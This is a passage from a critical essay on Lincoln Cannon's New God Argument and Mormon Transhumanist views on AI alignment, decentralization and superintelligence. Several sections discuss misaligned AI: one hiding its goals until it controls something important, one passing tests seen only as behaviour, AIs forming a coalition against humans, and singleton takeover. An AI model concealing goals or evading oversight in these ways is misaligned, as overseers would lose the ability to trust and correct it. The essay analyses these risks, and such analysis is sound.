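The God Conclusion joins two claims with "and", which creates a further problem that neither Wójtowicz nor Cannon raises in their exchange. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that a superhuman civilization created our world, and a 60 percent chance that such a civilization would be more compassionate than we are. Both claims are probable in the sense Cannon accepts. If they are independent, the chance that both are true is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent. A compassionate creator would then be improbable, even though the God Conclusion would be true as Cannon words it.

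Two independent, equally likely claims are probably both true only if each has a probability above about 71 percent. The claims may not be independent, and two claims at 60 percent can have a joint probability anywhere from 20 to 60 percent, depending on how far they tend to be true together. Cannon carefully gives each claim its own "probably". The presenters in 2008 were less careful and concluded that a civilization more benevolent than ours probably created our world, which doesn't follow from the two separate claims.

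Similar arithmetic affects the Creation Argument. Suppose that humanity has a 60 percent chance of surviving, and then a 60 percent chance of creating many worlds. If these figures describe how often civilizations succeed, f is 0.36, and with a large N almost everyone lives in a created world. But the figures might instead reflect our uncertainty about something common to all civilizations, such as whether anybody can simulate a conscious mind. Then there is a 36 percent chance that created worlds exist in large numbers, and roughly the same chance that ours is one of them. Extinction, abstinence and creation would each be less likely than not, so Cannon's claim that at least one of them is probable would be false.

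### Cooperation and compassion

Another weakness of the Compassion Argument, also missing from that exchange, is that agents can cooperate with each other while harming outsiders. Pig farmers can share their equipment, honour every contract and vote on every decision, and still send the pigs to slaughter, because the pigs have nothing to bargain with.

In *Why Decentralization Is Essential to Human Thriving*, Cannon (2021) argues that intelligent agents cooperate when they need help or permission from others to get resources, and that "morality is essentially cooperation." In his 2024 essay, he expects cooperation when an intelligence has about as much power as those around it. People in a created world would have almost no power compared with their creators, who would need neither their help nor their permission. By Cannon's own reasoning, the creators could share power perfectly among themselves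 and have no reason to treat us well.

He has answered a related worry, that decentralization can lead to tribalism and war. He calls that outcome fragmentation, in which some groups still hold centralized power, and says true decentralization has to extend throughout a system. Such decentralization would protect us only if our creators had included us in their system and given us some power over what they do.

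The abandoned Charity Argument from creation offers a better reply. Creators who suspect they have a creator have a motive to be kind even to the powerless. But the motive is weak, because they can't be sure that anyone is watching or what conduct the watcher would reward. The presenters also suggested that creators might love their creations as parents love their children. That is possible, but it has nothing to do with decentralized power.

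### A history full of suffering

Humanity's evolutionary history includes hundreds of millions of years of predation and disease, followed by wars and famines. A civilization more compassionate than ours would have a strong reason not to recreate it. In *The Problem of Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis*, Facal (2024) argues that the problem of evil makes it less likely that we are in a simulation. People have gradually extended moral concern to more kinds of beings, and Facal infers that simulators would probably extend it to the beings they simulate.

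If so, compassion makes abstinence more likely, and each half of the New God Argument makes the other less likely to be true. In the example with two claims at 60 percent, the joint probability would then be below 36 percent. Atheists could also trust that humanity will survive, share power and become more compassionate, and for that reason expect it to create kinder things and never worlds like ours. These atheists would not distrust humanity's compassionate or creative potential, as Cannon writes that atheism may entail.

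Someone who believes in simulators can also avoid the problem by giving up the claim that the simulators are good. In *Natural Evil*, Dainton argues that natural evil is much less of a puzzle if the makers of our world may not be divine. Crummett explains that, on this view, apparently natural evils are wrongs committed by the people who made our simulation. Cannon can't use this solution because he needs the creators to be compassionate.

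Cannon (2012) argues in *Would It Be Moral to Create a World like Ours?* that nothing justifies any specific evil, but that the risk of evil may be justified if good is impossible without it. Given how much evil there is, he thinks a compassionate creator must want nothing less than to produce more compassionate creators. For these new creators to become independent, their own creator must gradually give up control, as parents do with a growing child. He points out that people who have children, or try to build artificial general intelligence, also expose new beings to evil.

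In *Why Does God Let Bad Things Happen?*, Cannon (2020) adds that nobody could understand good without some experience of bad, and that a God who wanted only to prevent bad things could annihilate the world. He also believes God's compassion comes partly from having suffered.

This answer works best for the harm that people do to each other, because independent creators have to be free to choose badly. It works less well for animals that suffered long before people existed, or for infants who die before they can learn anything. A need for contrast between good and bad doesn't explain the amount of suffering, since a much gentler world would still contain some of both.

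The Fecundity Assumption makes Cannon's answer harder to defend. Parents accept a risk that their child will fall ill, but they don't choose the illness. Creators who copied their own evolutionary history would know in advance that it included disease and predation on a vast scale. Cannon would have to show that people can't become independent and compassionate without such a history, and neither essay explains why a gentler one would fail.

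## Superintelligence and AI in Latter-day Saint terms

The New God Argument concerns superhuman beings who may already exist. Cannon and the association also apply Latter-day Saint ideas to those people may soon build. Cannon defines superintelligence as intelligence greater than that of its evolutionary ancestors in every way, so an AI that surpassed people at mathematics but not at persuasion would not qualify.

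### Theology as an early science of superintelligence

In *Theology May Become a Science of Superintelligence*, Cannon (2017) compares theology to astrology and alchemy. Over generations, astrologers and alchemists learned which of their methods worked, and so took the first steps towards astronomy and chemistry. Cannon thinks theologians may be doing the same for a future science of superintelligence. In his view, people asked for millennia whether a superintelligence would be friendly, but they called it God. Many who argue about the question today suppose they are the first to ask it. He grants that theology is not a science and that parts of it may be dead ends. The leaders of the Mormon Transhumanist Association go further and expect religious frameworks to be essential for handling new technology.

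The comparison leaves out that astrology was useful to astronomers because of its records. Babylonian astrologers wrote down the dates of eclipses, and Greek astronomers could use those dates without believing that an eclipse foretold the death of a king. For theology to be useful in the same way, theologians would need observations that both believers and sceptics can check.

In a 2026 episode of his podcast, *Lincoln Cannon*, Cannon argues that people can be sure of what they feel and think, and that they know God by recognizing godhood in their own experience. But he also warns that good feelings can mislead. Being sure of a feeling doesn't make someone sure of its cause, and nobody else can inspect the feeling. In another episode he calls God natural and the physical universe "scientifically accessible", but he doesn't name an observation that would show whether a superintelligence exists.

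AI systems are a better candidate, because researchers can test them repeatedly and compare results. Theologians could then supply hypotheses. For example, the Doctrine and Covenants warns that almost everyone who gains a little authority begins to abuse it (D&C 121:39), and an experimenter could check whether AI agents do the same. But the data would come from computer scientists, who already collect it without help from theologians. Cannon's two examples are also a favourable selection, since palmistry is ancient too and no science grew out of it.

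### How far intelligence limits goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. His best-known example is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make paperclips, and which uses up everything within reach, including people, to make them. It might understand human morality perfectly and still have no reason to act on it.

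Cannon (2012), in *How strong are constraints on intelligent purpose?*, pointed out that Bostrom allows three exceptions, which he calls weak:

- A very simple mind can't have very complex goals, because it lacks the memory.
- A mind may have to integrate its goals with the way it makes decisions, which takes processing power. Cannon wasn't sure he understood this one.
- A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

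Cannon thought the first and third were strong, and he widened the third to say that any agent whose purpose undermines it, even indirectly, can't last as it is. Two years later, in *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?*, Cannon (2014) accepted that final goals can vary far more than people expect from their experience of humans and animals, and that this may be dangerous. In *The Semi-Orthogonality Hypothesis*, Cannon (2015) combined these points into the hypothesis that intelligence and goals are only partly independent. He added that a mind's structure can exclude even simple goals, since people are more complex than butterflies but may be unable to want what a butterfly wants.

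None of these limits excludes the paperclip maker. The limit on complexity restricts simple minds, so a more intelligent AI has a wider range of possible goals, good and bad. The limit on self-undermining goals means that an AI wouldn't last if it destroyed what it depended on, but an AI with its own factories and power stations might not depend on people. Even a self-defeating AI could kill everyone before it failed. Structural limits would help if engineers knew how to build a mind that couldn't form cruel goals, but Cannon doesn't suggest how they might.

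Cannon doesn't claim to have removed the danger. He ends the 2015 essay by warning that people carelessly expect a superintelligence to share their aims, so he and Bostrom differ more in emphasis than in practical advice. In *Semi-Orthogonality Hypothesis*, a later summary on his website, he proposes a much stronger limit, that a superintelligence probably can't persist unless it cooperates and decentralizes power. This would matter greatly for safety, but it doesn't follow from the limits above. It depends on the Compassion Argument, and so has the same gap between cooperation and compassion.

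In *Artificial Intelligence*, also on the site, Cannon accepts that an AI's final goals may conflict with human ones. He hopes that a balance of power can still align its instrumental goals, the ones it pursues as means to something else. A shopkeeper who dislikes his customers will serve them honestly while he needs their money. An AI would likewise serve people honestly only while it needed something from them.

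### Decentralized power as a safeguard

Cannon wants power to be roughly equal so that no one agent becomes so strong that it needs nobody else. In *The Decentralization of God*, he argues from game theory that a large disparity in power lets the stronger coerce the weaker.

At the association's 2024 conference, Cannon applied this to AI by retelling the Council in Heaven with humans in the place of the Gods. He published the retelling afterwards in *The Second War in Heaven* (Cannon, 2024). The Gods of his story give bodies to spirits who will share power, and deny them to spirits who want to dominate or to serve a dominator. Humans likewise test AIs, upgrade those that prove aligned and withhold upgrades from the rest. Like Lucifer, one AI offers to upgrade everyone if humans hand over their power. Cannon wants people to refuse and to choose the "decentralized acceleration of intelligence",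 in themselves as well as in machines. He rejects both indiscriminate acceleration and indiscriminate deceleration.

That December, Cannon (2024) made a more practical proposal in *Blockchain Defenses Against the Singleton*. He called singletons the greatest threat to humanity's future and proposed "formal decentralization", which spreads authority but keeps the rule of law. The United States already has some of it, in the separation of powers between branches of government and between the states and the federal government. Cannon thinks that blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain so that no single operator controls it, could allow more. He admits that he doesn't know the details, but says he has seen nothing more promising. A blockchain can keep hard-to-falsify records of votes and payments, but it can't stop a superintelligence from persuading the voters or taking over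 the computers.

Cannon (2025), in *Peter Thiel Recognizes the Antichrist*, put the same idea in biblical terms. Thiel, a technology investor, had told the *New York Times* that people's default answer to existential risk is world government, which could end in a totalitarian state. Cannon agreed, and identified the Antichrist with any power that promises "peace and safety" in return for people's agency. The two men disagree about regulation. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, Thiel's Antichrist is a regulator of technology and climate. Cannon, however, wrote in the blockchain essay that formal decentralization must eventually include regulation of its own.

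Spreading powerful AI also gives more people the means to do harm. Suppose each holder of a dangerous system has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it, independently of the others. The chance of a catastrophe in a given year is then about 0.5 percent with five holders and about 63 percent with 1,000. A balance of power deters people who fear retaliation, but not attackers who are suicidal or whom nobody can identify.

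Biological weapons are the usual example. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, was privately telling people that AI might help make them in as little as 12 to 18 months. Such abilities could spread through open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

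Cannon can't easily reply that defenders will have AI too, because he assumed in the 2012 version of his Compassion Argument that destructive capacity grows faster than defensive capacity. He concedes that AI could strengthen central powers as well as their opponents, and that people must steer its development deliberately.

He could answer better by separating authority over a technology from possession of it. Giving several officials a veto over a nuclear missile launch spreads control without giving anyone an extra missile. Independent bodies could likewise share control of an advanced AI while its weights stayed secret. Shared control fits his examples from American government better than open release does, but he doesn't distinguish authority from possession.

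A large number of AIs would not automatically keep each other in check, either. In his 2024 talk, the voices for decentralization say that decentralized superintelligences would almost certainly cooperate and that their cooperation would ensure alignment. But if the AIs cooperated only with each other, humans would face a coalition.

### Educating AI

The association's leaders also use the Council in Heaven as a model for alignment, the problem of getting an AI's goals to fit human ones. Youngblood's 2023 essay *Algorithmic Advent* compares the problem to one he has with his dog. The dog has learned to stay off the couch when people are around, but he still wants to be on it, and the family finds evidence that he gets up there when they go out. An AI might likewise learn to hide its goals until it controlled something important.

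Youngblood's answer comes from the Council. In that account, God organized a world in which his spirit children could gradually show that he could trust them, rather than giving them power at once or keeping them as slaves. Youngblood suggests that humans might treat AIs as "a form of spiritual offspring" and give them the same chance. The Mormon Transhumanist Association compares Lucifer's plan to AI approaches that put control above everything else, and God's plan to mentoring. Its leaders want AI to be trustworthy rather than perfectly controlled, and think that achieving this is more like education than engineering.

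The comparison matters morally only if an AI is a moral agent. Lucifer's plan was wrong because it would have destroyed the agency of beings who had it. Fitting a guard to a saw doesn't wrong the saw, because a saw has no agency. If AIs are more like saws than like children, strict control takes no agency from them, and the story of the Council in Heaven is no reason to avoid it.

Cannon's *God, Humanity, and Artificial Intelligence* responds to a 2025 speech in Istanbul by Gerrit W. Gong, an apostle of the church. Cannon argues from scripture that agency comes in degrees. In the Book of Moses, God gives humans their knowledge on the day he creates them, and their agency in Eden (Moses 7:32). Jesus also did not receive a fullness at first. Cannon writes that AIs have less moral agency than humans but may gain more if people help them.

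This keeps the analogy but changes what follows from it. Parents give a toddler less freedom than a teenager because the toddler can't yet use it well. If AIs are at an early stage, developers should control them closely now and relax that control as evidence of good judgement builds up. The early years would therefore involve a good deal of engineering.

Even if AIs are full moral agents, the analogy has a weakness, because the Gods in the story could safely let their children fail. In Cannon's telling, a third of the spirits rebelled and the Gods threw them out of heaven, but humans might not be able to do the same to a superintelligence. The Gods are also supposed to know their children's hearts, while human examiners see mostly behaviour. Youngblood's dog, for example, would pass any test given with the family in the room. Human examiners would also need the power to refuse upgrades,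 which is hard to combine with the rough equality Cannon wants between people and machines.

Some developers are already trying something like moral education. The Salt Lake Tribune article describes how Anthropic met confidentially with dozens of religious scholars, and consulted an unnamed Latter-day Saint apostle, about how to give its models good character. Olah reasoned that the world would be safer if the models themselves chose goodness. He and his colleagues also suggested that the models might be conscious, and some of the scholars left ready to take that possibility seriously. Consciousness would not settle whether the models have agency, though, since a mouse is probably conscious but nobody holds it responsible for what it does.

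### Integration, and whether to slow down

In *The Urgency of Superintelligent Communion* (March 2026), Cannon wrote that the central risk is that machine intelligence "diverges from human interests", not that machines become too intelligent. His remedy is "intimate integration" of human and machine intelligence. He believes that theosis happens to communities, not isolated individuals, and that religion, which he calls the most powerful social technology, can give the integrated community a shared purpose. He also thinks the opportunity to shape superintelligence is passing.

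He doesn't describe the integration in detail. Youngblood had argued in 2023 that humans can keep their agency only by gradually merging with their machines, since they would stop progressing whether AIs kept them as pets or hunted them as prey. He compared the merger to glasses and pacemakers. But an AI, unlike a pacemaker, might have goals. If a person's mind merged with such a system, the person's goals could change to match the AI's, rather than the reverse. A company that controlled the connection would also have the kind of centralized power that Cannon fears. And the merger may come too late, because engineers can improve software much faster than surgeons can safely alter brains.

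In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, called for a six-month pause on the most powerful AI systems, and the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to shut down their development entirely. In *AI Apocalypse*, Cannon (2023) agreed with Yudkowsky that the risk is momentous, and thought he was probably right that humanity will be destroyed unless a superintelligence aligned with human values already exists. But Cannon rejected a moratorium because secretive developers would ignore it and falling hardware costs would make them harder to catch. He drew on the transhumanist philosopher Max More, who also opposed a pause but wanted some corporate secrecy to keep dangerous methods from bad actors, which is hard to combine with open release.

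The debate has since moved to longer delays. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Neither Cannon nor the association appears to have taken a public position on slowing AI in 2026. The closest statement is Cannon's remark in March that the remedy for divergence is "not retreat". But his story of the second Council seems to favor delay, since humans in it upgrade only the AIs that have proved aligned. If nobody can yet test alignment reliably, that rule would require developers to wait.

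### The Advent Clock

The Mormon Transhumanist Association plans to build a dashboard that measures how close humanity is to superhumanity. It reverses the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* uses to show how near the world is to catastrophe. The association's page *The Advent Clock* calls the dashboard "a prophecy and not a prediction" because its designers hope that an encouraging forecast will lead people to make it come true.

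The clock will give two readings. The first is the probability that humanity succeeds, which the Mormon Transhumanist Association sets out in its methodology as a product of two parts:

success = attainment × survival

For attainment, the designers list 41 domains, from frontier AI and longevity medicine to press freedom and fertility. They multiply the probabilities of reaching a superhuman threshold in each, and count the more important domains more than once. For survival, they list 39 hazards, including misaligned superintelligence and asteroid impact, and multiply the chances of escaping each. They multiply so that success in one area can't hide a disaster in another.

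The second reading, proximity, measures how far humanity has come. Each domain gets a score from 0, at a published baseline, to 1, at the superhuman threshold. The designers take the weighted geometric mean, multiplying the scores and taking the root that matches the total weight. If twelve equally weighted domains all stand at 0.8, the plain product is about 0.07, but the geometric mean is 0.8. Hazards don't affect this reading because surviving an event such as an asteroid impact can't be partly complete.

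The clock has no numbers yet. The project is still being planned, and the association is raising money to gather data. But the design already makes a low first reading likely. If every domain counted once and had a 95 percent chance of success, attainment would be about 12 percent. If every hazard had only a 1 percent chance of being fatal, survival would be about 68 percent, and overall success about 8 percent. Part of this pessimism is artificial, because the first version treats the domains as independent. The designers admit this is a simplification, and in reality a country with good courts is also likely to have less corruption. It is also odd to make every domain essential, since a civilization could presumably be superhuman without exceptional openness to trade.

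A low estimate of humanity's chances would be a problem for the New God Argument, whose Courage Assumption puts them above 50 percent. The argument's designers reply that the assumption is a resolution, not a forecast, and that God's existence doesn't depend on humanity's survival, because creators exist if even one civilization anywhere succeeds. That is true, but Cannon concludes that such a civilization probably created *our* world. His conclusion requires created worlds to outnumber original ones, and a single success among a vast number of failures might not produce enough created worlds.

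The list of hazards includes both malevolent actors and extreme concentrations of power. Open release of AI could increase the risk from malevolent actors while reducing the concentration of power, so a calibrated clock would require the association to estimate whether decentralization makes people safer overall.

### The church's guidance

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints gives its members more modest advice. In a handbook section announced in *Church Handbook Offers Enduring Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it allows them to use AI for research, editing and translation, but tells them that AI can't replace divine inspiration or the work of seeking it. Gong has become the church's main voice on the subject. In Athens in May 2026, according to the church's news release *With a Moral Compass AI Could Offer the Gift of Possibility* (2026), he warned against a "winner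 takes all" race and asked developers to protect human moral agency and preserve the human ability to pause AI. In September, Gong (2026) argued in *AI is not value–neutral* that a few people should not dictate the values in AI systems. Cannon and the association share his concern for agency, his wish for AI with a moral compass and his distrust of concentrated power, but disagree with him about what AI is and may become. Gong calls AI a tool, and he said in 2025 that it "is not God and cannot be God". Cannon agrees that AI is not humanity's God, but he thinks "tool" is generally the wrong word for something that may acquire a moral compass, and he hopes that AIs will become co-creators in God's image. Gong's request to preserve the ability to pause AI also leaves room for slowing down, whereas Cannon has not left such room and dismissed a moratorium as unworkable.
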